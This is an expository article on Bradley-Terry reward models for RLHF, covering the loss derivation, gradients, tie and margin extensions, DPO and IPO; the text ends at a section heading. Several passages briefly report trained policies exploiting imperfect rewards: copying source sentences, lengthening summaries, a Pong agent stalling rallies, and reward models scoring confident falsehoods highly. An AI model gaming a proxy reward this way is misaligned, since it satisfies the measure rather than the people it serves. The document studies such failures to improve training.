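# Bradley-Terry reward models: learning a score from pairwise human judgements

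## From pairwise judgements to a reward score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, called the score or reward. Developers use these scores to train language models. A training run requires scores for perhaps millions of responses, far more than people could read, so developers fit the reward model to a much smaller set of human judgements and use it to score the rest. These are usually pairwise judgements, in which a judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one.

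Turning pairwise judgements into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, describes reward models of this type as the most common. The assumption is strong because each response gets a single score, regardless of who the judge is or what they care about, and those scores must account for every choice, apart from chance.

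### Why people compare responses

Some qualities are easy to recognise but hard to define. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different language model, and asks which is better. Most readers can answer, but nobody has a formula for scoring such poems.

People tend to compare two answers more consistently than they mark each one out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked for absolute numbers in early experiments and found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players from human feedback and found consistent comparisons much easier to get than consistent scores. Statisticians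 had reached a similar view about taste testing decades earlier. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, advised giving people only a few samples at a time because this makes judging easier and tires the senses less.

Comparisons can also make the reward model easier to fit. Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that compared video clips using their true rewards. They fitted one network to these comparisons and another to each clip's true total reward. The comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that exact totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

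A judge who finds text A slightly better than text B records the same choice as a judge who finds it vastly better, so the size of the difference has to be inferred from how often judges pick A. Judges often disagree. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25%. In Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues' *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers choosing between two summaries agreed with one another 73% of the time, and their hired judges agreed with them 77% of the time. A model of such choices has to predict probabilities, because a rule that always picks the same winner can't fit judgements that conflict.

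### How the comparisons enter training

The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used it to summarise Reddit posts. They started with a policy that they had already trained to imitate human-written summaries. A policy here is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. For each post, they sampled summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the starting policy and the post's author. Judges then picked the better summary in each pair. The team released a dataset of 64,832 of these comparisons.

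Next, to build the reward model, they took a language model that had been through the same imitation training, added a layer that turns its internal state into one number, and trained the network to predict which summary the judges chose. The training loss falls as the chosen summary's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

Finally they trained the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards summaries that score well. The reward includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

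R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the post, y is the summary and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives the summary, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. If the policy has become ten times as likely to write some summary, the penalty on that summary is 2.3 times λ. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its summaries close to the sort that the reward model saw in training.

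Developers can repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons of what the new policy writes. For Ziegler and colleagues' Reddit summaries, judges preferred the policy trained with new comparisons 71% of the time, but new comparisons made no difference on simpler style tasks. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and its rallies went on indefinitely.

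The summaries improved. Judges preferred those from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. Some of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the preference for them by about 5%. The result supports the procedure as a whole, but it is weaker evidence for the Bradley-Terry assumption, because a score can be good enough to train on even when people's choices don't fit that assumption.

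### The Bradley-Terry model in two forms

In its older form the model gives each response a positive strength p. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths combined:

P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

With strengths of 3 and 1, judges pick A three times in four. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a network whose output can be any number, so reward models use the logarithm of the strength as the score: r = log p, or equivalently p = e^r. Putting this into the formula and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives the second form:

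P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. The two forms agree on the example. The logarithms of 3 and 1 are 1.10 and 0, and the sigmoid of their difference, 1.10, is 0.75.

If judges pick A over B with probability p, the odds on A are p/(1 − p). Under the model, these odds equal p_A/p_B, which is 3 to 1 here. The score gap, r_A − r_B, is exactly the logarithm of these odds, called the log-odds.

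| Score gap, r_A − r_B | Ratio of strengths, p_A/p_B | Probability that a judge prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 |

The first point of difference in score raises the probability by 23 percentage points, and the next by only 15. Gaps also add up. Suppose judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Both gaps are 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, and the model predicts that judges will prefer A to C 88% of the time, before anyone has compared them. If judges preferred A to C only 60% of the time, no three scores could reproduce all three figures.

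The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Because judges compare responses to the same prompt, the added constant could even differ from one prompt to the next. Stiennon and colleagues fixed a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. Doubling every score does change the probabilities. A difference of 1 becomes 2, which raises a 73% preference to 88%.

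### Where the model came from

The idea of deriving a scale from paired choices goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone wanted to place things like handwriting specimens and children's drawings on a scale of excellence. He started from the fact that the same person, shown the same pair twice, may choose differently. He supposed that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and he spaced the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The proportion of judgements in favour of one specimen then gives its distance from the other. He thought it safe to pool the judgements of a group, provided the group was not "split in some curious way" over particular elements of a specimen. The same condition applies to reward models, because they also pool the judgements of many people.

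*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) notes that models fitted with Thurstone's bell curve and with the sigmoid are usually very similar, so the choice between them makes little difference in practice. Both models assume that each item has a single number and that probabilities depend only on the differences between these numbers, and this assumption matters more than the choice of curve.

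The strengths formula first appeared in a paper on chess, Ernst Zermelo's *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (1929, English translation 2001). Zermelo noted that counting wins ranks players well when all of them play the same number of games, but fails when a tournament ends early. He instead estimated the strengths that made the actual results most probable, and applied this method to the New York tournament of 1924. Glickman writes in *Introductory note to 1928* that the subject then received little attention for about 25 years, and that the researchers who revived it may not have known of Zermelo's paper. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, still in use, are based on the same model.

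Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the formula independently in 1952, and it is named after them. According to *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000), they also recommended comparing items by the logarithms of their strengths, which is the scale reward models use. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula from an axiom about choice, and some authors add his name to the model.

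Christiano and colleagues brought the Bradley-Terry model into modern reinforcement learning in 2017. Their judges compared video clips one or two seconds long, and the score of a clip was the sum of the predicted rewards within it. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. The plain model gives mistakes almost no probability when the difference between two scores is large enough, but people still make them.

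In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model, GPT-2. Their judges picked the best of four texts, and the reward model gave each text a probability of being picked equal to its strength divided by the sum of all four strengths. With two texts, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. For continuing a passage in a given style, 5,000 such choices were enough for judges to prefer the trained model to the original 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries, where the policy trained with 60,000 choices learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The team suspected that some judges had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. For the 2020 work, Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their judges closely and monitored how often the judges' choices matched the researchers' own.

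### Scoring responses that nobody has compared

The method changed between the taste tests and the language models, although the formula stayed the same. Bradley analyses 372 comparisons from a tasting of four versions of one product. Nobody compared the third version with the fourth, but both were compared with the other two, and their fitted strengths of 0.229 and 0.143 imply that tasters would prefer the third to the fourth about 62% of the time. The classical model can fill in a missing pair like this one, but it cannot score a fifth version until someone has tasted it against the others, because each strength belongs to one item on a fixed list.

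A reward model computes each score from the text of the prompt and the response, using one function for all responses, rather than looking it up in a list. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that this allows predictions for pairs outside the data. An earlier version of the Bradley-Terry model by A. Springall, described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model*, computes the logarithm of an item's strength as a weighted sum of its measured features. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a large neural network.

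The change adds a second assumption, that the network can compute the right score for text unlike any it has seen. The first assumption, that one score per response can explain people's choices, is still needed. Policy training depends heavily on the second, because the policy keeps producing new text and is trained towards whatever scores highest. When a reward model goes wrong, either assumption may have failed.

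The data also differ in how many times each pair is judged. Bradley's tasters compared the first two versions 140 times, so we can count how often each won. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five judges and the rest to one. A single judgement can't show how often an option would win, so the network has to infer probabilities by pooling similar pairs.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the assumption

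When people judge the same pairs repeatedly, one can test the model directly by comparing the observed frequencies with the predicted ones. Bradley did so for the four versions of the product and found no reason to doubt the fit, because chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large about a third of the time. In his experience, the model usually fits data from food and consumer testing. When it doesn't, one item often has a characteristic that the others lack.

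Records that identify the judge can reveal a different problem. In a small example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two people tasted pork from pigs on three diets, and each compared every pair of diets five times.

| Diet | Times judge 1 preferred it (of 10) | Times judge 2 preferred it (of 10) | Both together (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Second | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Third | 7 | 3 | 10 |

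The pooled column suggests mild preferences that chance could easily explain. The separate columns differ by more than chance readily explains, and one judge ranks the first diet last while the other ranks it first. A single set of scores fitted to the pooled choices would describe neither judge. Choice data of this kind can reveal such a split, but not how much it harms a policy trained on the pooled score.

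Researchers can prove mathematically which patterns of choice a single score can reproduce and what the fitting procedure returns for the rest, but they need data from real judges to learn how often those patterns occur. In experiments where the true reward is known, they can measure whether the learned score recovers it and whether the trained policy earns more of it. Ziegler and colleagues ran such an experiment with a program in place of the human judge. A policy trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of the program's choices did nearly as well as one trained directly on the reward. But the program always picked the text with the higher reward, which people do not always do, so the experiment tests the fitting and the training more than it tests any account of human choice.

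Researchers can test whether another objective works better in practice by training models on the same comparisons with different losses. A loss that does better may not model human choice more accurately, because it may simply be easier to optimise. Reports from deployed systems cover the judges, prompts and users that developers ultimately care about, but companies tend to change many things between releases, so it is hard to attribute a success or failure to the Bradley-Terry assumption.

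## The training loss, step by step

### From choices to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into probabilities of choice. Training works in the other direction, estimating scores from recorded choices. Developers use maximum likelihood, as Zermelo did to rate chess players, to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose judges compare responses A and B four times and pick A three times. If A leads by a gap of g, the model gives each choice of A the probability sigmoid(g) and the choice of B the probability 1 − sigmoid(g). The probability of all four choices is then

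sigmoid(g)³ × (1 − sigmoid(g))

This is largest when sigmoid(g) is 3/4, which means that g = log 3 = 1.10. The fitted gap reproduces the observed frequency.

With thousands of comparisons the product becomes too small for a computer to handle. Developers therefore take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and has its maximum in the same place. They flip the sign so that lower is better, and average over the comparisons:

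loss = − average of log sigmoid( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

This formula is the Bradley-Terry loss, where x is the prompt, y_c is the chosen response, y_r is the rejected response and r is the reward model's score. If g is now the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, each term equals log(1 + e^(−g)). Both forms are common in the literature.

Lambert points out that the logarithm has to come before the averaging. In the example, the average probability the model gives the four recorded choices is (1 + 2·sigmoid(g))/4, which keeps rising as the gap g grows. Maximising it would make the gap infinite, even though B won one of the four comparisons. The average logarithm penalises a large gap heavily for that one choice of B, so it peaks at a gap of 1.10.

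Even at the best score gap, the average loss in this example is 0.562, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives every response the same score. So when judges split three to one, predicting that split perfectly lowers the loss by less than a fifth, and a loss well above zero doesn't necessarily mean the reward model is bad.

The loss is the same as in logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Fang and colleagues explain that in the classical model, each comparison has an input of +1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 for everything else, and the fitted weights are the scores. A reward model computes scores with a neural network instead of fitting a separate weight for each item, but the last step is still a logistic regression on the difference between two scores.

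The Bradley-Terry formula in this loss is a softmax over two scores. A softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The undated note *From Bradley-Terry to InfoNCE* uses this identity to connect reward models with InfoNCE, a loss for training networks to pick a matching item out of a longer list. Researchers call losses of this family contrastive. The reward model's training data contain no correct scores, only records of which response a judge preferred to another.

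### How hard each comparison pulls

Training adjusts the network's weights in whichever direction lowers the loss, and the gradient gives the strength of each adjustment. Differentiating one term of the loss with respect to the gap gives

d/dg log(1 + e^(−g)) = −e^(−g) / (1 + e^(−g)) = −(1 − sigmoid(g))

The minus sign means a larger gap always lowers the loss. The size, 1 − sigmoid(g), is the probability the model assigned to the judge making the opposite choice.

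| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Probability given to the judge's choice | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is about 40 times as large for a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order by one point as for a pair that it ranks in the right order by four. Training updates therefore come mostly from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or gives similar scores.

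To get from the gap to the network's weights, we multiply by the effect of each weight on the gap:

gradient for the weights = −(1 − sigmoid(g)) × ( ∇r(x, y_c) − ∇r(x, y_r) )

The gradient ∇r lists how fast the score changes with each weight. The update pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal force, so anything that affects both scores equally cancels. If both responses in every pair are fluent English, the comparisons contain no direct evidence that fluent English is better than gibberish.

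The weighting has a drawback when judges make mistakes. Suppose the model has correctly learned that one response is better by four points, but a judge picks the other. The gap for that record is −4, so the loss is 4.018 and the gradient's magnitude is 0.982, close to its maximum of 1. Late in training, the comparisons with the largest gradients are therefore a mixture of the model's errors and the judges' errors.

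### What the loss leaves undetermined

Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves the gaps between the scores unchanged, so the loss stays the same. For example, a reward model has the same loss as a copy that gives ten extra points to every answer to a cooking question. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only in this way. It proves that equivalent functions predict the same choices and, under a KL penalty, have the same best policy. The policy has no control over the prompt, so a bonus added to every answer to that prompt doesn't favour one answer over another.

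The classical model has only one free constant if the comparisons link all the items together. Fang and colleagues state this condition in terms of a graph whose points are items and whose lines are comparisons. Reward-model data do not meet the condition, because judges compare only responses to the same prompt. No chain of comparisons connects an answer about cooking to an answer about tax law, so each prompt has its own free constant. If the cooking answer scores 3 and the tax answer scores 1, the cooking answer is not necessarily better.

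Because one network scores all the prompts, the constants it ends up with are not arbitrary, and scores may be roughly comparable across prompts anyway. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its family of chat models, reports that the reward scores matched three annotators' ratings on a seven-point scale well overall. During policy training, Meta also applied one cut-off to all prompts, replacing the helpfulness score with the safety reward model's score whenever the safety score fell below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a test set, this cut-off caught 55% of the unsafe responses, and 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. The loss does not guarantee comparable scores, so a team that uses them this way has to check them against other data, as Meta did.

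Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, who built OpenAI's InstructGPT, shifted their reward scores so that human-written answers averaged zero, as Stiennon and colleagues had (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Christiano and colleagues also rescaled their scores to a constant spread. Shifting doesn't affect the best policy, but rescaling does when there is a KL penalty, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving λ, the weight on the penalty.

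Shifts that vary from prompt to prompt can still make reinforcement learning harder. The reward rises and falls as the prompts change, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. Rafailov and colleagues note that this can make the updates noisy and learning unstable.

### Scores that grow without limit

The loss is 0.018 at a gap of 4 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8, and it never reaches zero. If judges always pick A over B, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimizes it.

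Lester Ford found in 1957 that the classical model has finite best-fitting scores exactly when, for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Fang and colleagues give the simplest case that fails this condition, an item that wins every comparison. Typical reward-model data fail it almost everywhere, because most pairs are judged only once, so the rejected response never beat the chosen one.

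The problem can occur even when people's preferences aren't unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a response that people would prefer 80% of the time. In a small sample, it may win every time. With three judgements, this happens 51% of the time, and the best-fitting gap is then infinite, although the correct gap is 1.39.

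Once a large network orders every training pair correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, without learning anything new about quality. If the score gap in every pair is 1, doubling the scores lowers the loss from 0.313 to 0.127, and doubling them again lowers it further. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for losses built on graded ratings in *Beyond Binary Preferences*.

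Inflated scores also weaken the KL penalty, and this effect matters more for the finished policy. Training balances the policy's reward against its distance from the starting model, and an infinite difference in reward outweighs any finite penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the best policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the penalty's weight λ.

One remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large scores or large weights to the loss. If a pair has one judgement and we add 0.1 times the square of the score gap to its loss, the gap that minimises the loss drops from infinity to 1.18, which gives a predicted preference of 76%. Such a penalty has the same effect as a prior belief that extreme scores are unlikely. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights, and adjusted the penalty so that the loss on held-out comparisons stayed between 1.1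 and 1.5 times the training loss.

Early stopping works because large gaps take a long time to reach. At a gap of 4, the magnitude of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is already down to 0.018, so training on each comparison once or twice is unlikely to widen the gap much further. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this incomplete fit is a large part of why ordinary RLHF works in practice, since the KL penalty still has some effect when the reward gap stays well short of its optimum at infinity.

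Both remedies affect what the scores mean. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 2 means that the higher-scored response is preferred 88% of the time. In a trained network, the size of the gap also depends on the learning rate, the penalty and when training stopped, so one would have to check the 88% against held-out judgements before relying on it.

### The network and the training run

To produce a score, a reward model usually replaces a language model's next-token prediction layer with a linear head. The model processes tokens (words or pieces of words) from left to right and computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, at each one. The head multiplies the numbers in the last token's state by learned weights and adds up the results. It uses the last token because only that state can depend on the whole prompt and response.

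In outline, the training loop is short:

```
for batch in comparisons:                    # one pass over the data
    s_c = head(last_state(prompt + chosen))
    s_r = head(last_state(prompt + rejected))
    loss = mean(log(1 + exp(s_r - s_c)))
    update language model and head to lower loss
```

The same network scores both responses, and after training it can score one response alone. If the head adds a constant to every score, the constant cancels in s_r − s_c, so the comparisons don't train it. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore set the zero point of their scores after training without affecting any prediction.

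*Llama 2* started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that both would contain the same knowledge. A reward model that lacks some of the policy's knowledge may give high scores to confident falsehoods that it can't detect. Ouyang and colleagues accepted some of this risk by using reward models with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion, because the smaller models saved computation and training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

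Reward models are usually trained for one epoch, or one pass over the data. The Llama 2 team found that training longer could lead to overfitting, and used batches of 512 pairs. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced a large dataset of ratings by AI models, reports the same settings for its 13-billion-parameter reward model. Afsharrad and colleagues, however, trained theirs for eight epochs.

### Several responses to one prompt

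Reading a prompt takes time, so having a judge rank several responses together is faster than showing them in separate pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine.

When they shuffled these pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response appears in K − 1 pairs, so with nine responses the network trained on every response eight times. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one update:

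loss for one prompt = − [ 1 / (K(K − 1)/2) ] × sum over all pairs of log sigmoid( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

The fraction in front keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. The grouping also saves computation because the network processes each response once and reuses its score in every pair. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a smaller ranking, with three responses. For some prompts, annotators edited the chosen response to improve it, and the edited version ranked first, the chosen response second and the rejected response third. Meta put all the responses to a prompt into a single input, which made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

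Splitting a ranking into pairs treats judgements that depend on each other as if they were independent. Take responses A, B and C with strengths 3, 2 and 1, where a strength is e raised to the score. If a judge made three independent pairwise choices, the Bradley-Terry model would give a 20% chance of a preference cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If the judge ranks the three responses instead, a cycle is impossible.

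The Plackett-Luce model gives a probability to the whole ranking instead. It treats the judge as picking the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with a probability equal to the response's share of the remaining strength:

P(A, then B, then C) = [ p_A / (p_A + p_B + p_C) ] × [ p_B / (p_B + p_C) ]

For strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking the responses from strongest to weakest is 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and with two responses it reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert says that Starling, an early family of open chat models, used this type of loss. The pairwise version is still usable even though its independence assumption is false, and Fang and colleagues describe ways to justify the resulting scores as estimates.

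### Mistakes, ties and strength of preference

A judge's slip can pull almost as hard as a genuine error by the model. The 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed limits this pull. Half of the random answers go to each side, so the probability becomes

P(A over B) = 0.9 × sigmoid(r_A − r_B) + 0.05

The predicted probability can't fall below 0.05 or rise above 0.95, which caps the loss on any comparison at 3.00. For a record with a gap of −4, the gradient falls from 0.982 under the standard loss to 0.240, and at −8 it is only 0.006. The loss in effect treats such a record as a slip. That is sensible if slips are about as common as assumed, but it also gives little weight to a correct judgement when the model's scores are badly wrong.

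Judges can't always choose between two clips, so Christiano and colleagues let them mark the clips as equally good. They counted this as half a win for each, which pulls the gap between the clips' scores towards zero. They dropped pairs that people marked as impossible to compare. Counting ties as half-wins doesn't model how often ties occur, but Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) extended the Bradley-Terry model to give ties their own probability.

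Rao and Kupper suppose that a judge declares a winner only when one response seems better by more than a threshold t. In terms of scores,

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B − t)

P(B preferred) = sigmoid(r_B − r_A − t)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson instead gives the tie a strength of its own, ν·√(p_A·p_B), alongside the strengths of A and B. The number ν sets how common ties are, and each of the three outcomes gets its share of the total. The table uses t = log 2 and ν = 1, which make all three outcomes equally likely when the two responses are equally strong.

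| Strengths of A and B | Model | A preferred | Tie | B preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Either | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 and 1 | Rao-Kupper | 0.600 | 0.257 | 0.143 |
| 3 and 1 | Davidson | 0.523 | 0.302 | 0.174 |

In Davidson's version, the odds between A and B, excluding ties, remain 3 to 1, so the score gap is still the log of those odds. In Rao and Kupper's version, the odds rise to 4.2 to 1.

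Judges can also record how strongly they prefer a response. Llama 2's annotators had to pick one of two responses, and then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). The training loss included a margin m that depended on this rating:

loss = − log sigmoid( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m )

Afsharrad and colleagues list margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 among those that Meta tried. Once the scores of a "significantly better" pair differ by 3, the ordinary loss does little to widen the gap, since its gradient is 0.047. A margin of 3 raises the gradient to 0.5. Meta found that adding a margin could make the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses clearly differed. *UltraFeedback* calculated margins from differences in ratings and scaled them between 0 and 1, because its datasets used different rating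 scales and the mismatch could have made training unstable.

Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing its benefit shrink as the data grew. A plausible reason is that with enough comparisons, the network can learn the size of a difference from how consistently people choose between similar responses, so the ratings add little.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that the margin is an ad hoc addition to the loss, with hand-picked values and no model of how people assign ratings. The formula has a partial interpretation, because sigmoid(gap − m) is the probability of a win in Rao and Kupper's model with threshold m. But the loss penalizes only gaps that are too small, so a "slightly better" pair with a gap of 10 incurs almost no loss, even though a gap that large contradicts the rating.

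One proposed ordered model extends Rao and Kupper's by placing several thresholds on each side of zero. The probability of "slightly better" is the probability that the gap between the two scores, plus random noise, falls between two neighbouring thresholds, so the loss rises when the gap is too large as well as when it is too small. Training learns the thresholds together with the scores, and a penalty on the thresholds keeps both from growing without limit.

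They also describe two simpler methods. One multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the rating, so the strongest preference counts three times as much as the weakest. The other treats the rating as a probability, for example 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. The score gap that minimizes the loss for a pair is then finite, 2.94 for the strongest preference and 0.62 for the weakest, but somebody has to pick the probabilities.

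### Training the policy without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the Bradley-Terry loss can train a policy directly, with no separate reward network and no reinforcement learning. They called the method direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The derivation starts from the usual aim of policy training, which is to maximise, for each prompt,

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

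The first step is to find the best policy for a given reward function r, with π again standing for the policy and π₀ for the starting model:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

This policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the formula into the aim shows why no other policy does better. For any policy π, the aim equals λ·log Z(x) minus λ times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π is π*.

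Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it runs over every possible text. But we can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ · log[ π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + λ · log Z(x)

The reward is λ times the log-ratio of the policy to the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels:

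r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) = λ · log[ π*(y_c|x) / π₀(y_c|x) ] − λ · log[ π*(y_r|x) / π₀(y_r|x) ]

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. The last step is to replace π* with the policy in training, π, and put this gap into the usual loss:

DPO loss = − average of log sigmoid( λ · log[ π(y_c|x)/π₀(y_c|x) ] − λ · log[ π(y_r|x)/π₀(y_r|x) ] )

The training loss doesn't change if every score for a prompt is shifted by the same amount. This freedom makes raw scores hard to compare across prompts, but it also makes DPO possible. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses no generality under mild conditions, because every class of reward functions that differ only by such shifts contains one equal to λ times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's.

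Suppose λ is 0.1, and training has made the chosen response twice as likely as at the start and the rejected one half as likely. The gap is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, so the implied probability of preferring the chosen response is 53%. A gap of 1 would require the ratio between the two responses' probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000. Changes this large are possible because the probability of a long text is the product of many token probabilities, so small changes in each compound.

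The gradient has the same weight as before, 1 − sigmoid(gap), times λ. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, mostly for pairs that the policy has in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weight, the language model could degenerate. The loss still constrains only the gap. If both responses become ten times less likely, the gap stays the same, and the lost probability goes to responses that no judge has seen.

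DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. If that assumption holds exactly and each method reaches its optimum, DPO and RLHF produce the same policy. How they compare with real data and imperfect training is an empirical question.

### A finite target for each pair

Infinite gaps are a more direct problem for DPO, because it computes the gap from the policy's own probabilities. If the chosen response in a pair always wins, the loss keeps falling as the policy's probability for the rejected response goes to zero. In RLHF, the policy learns from a separate reward model, and fitting that model incompletely weakens this effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection, although developers can still stop training early.

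The paper traces the difficulty to log-odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO both maximise the average log-odds that the policy's response beats a rival, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds rise steeply as the chance of winning nears 100%, where they become infinite. Raising a response's chance of winning from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to its log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41.

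Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead maximises the plain probability of winning. A response's reward is then its Borda score, the probability that it beats a randomly drawn rival. This score lies between 0 and 1, so two rewards differ by at most 1, and the KL penalty still constrains the model even when judges are unanimous.

IPO also needs no reward network. Let h be the log-ratio of policy to starting model for the chosen response, minus the same log-ratio for the rejected one. DPO applies the sigmoid to λ·h. IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared error, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes for each pair as

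IPO loss = ( h − 1/(2λ) )²

IPO's target for h comes from counting each comparison in both orders. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so the errors are (h − 1/λ)² in one order and (−h − 0)² in the other, and their sum is smallest at h = 1/(2λ). With λ at 0.1, the target is 5. At that target, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times what it was under the starting model, and the loss rises if the ratio grows further. At the same point, DPO's gradient would still increase h, with a weight of 1 − sigmoid(0.5), or 0.38. A larger λ lowers IPO's target, which keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

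When judges split on a pair, the best value of h is the average of their opposing targets, if nothing else affects h for that pair. In a three-to-one split, this is half of the full target. Under IPO, h therefore still depends on how often people prefer a response, but in proportion to the majority's lead rather than the log-odds.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains that IPO's uniform target pushes nearly equal responses further apart than their true difference warrants, and limits the separation between responses when one is far better. With one judgement per pair, the target is the same whether the preference is slight or strong, so the policy can learn the difference only from similar pairs.

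## Theory: what must be true for one score to explain the choices

Training with the Bradley-Terry loss yields a score for every response, even if people do not choose in the way the model assumes. The scores can match the probabilities of people's choices exactly only if those probabilities satisfy a particular condition. Statisticians and psychologists have derived the model from several sets of assumptions, some more plausible than others for a person comparing two long answers.

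### Luce's axiom, noisy judgement and maximum entropy

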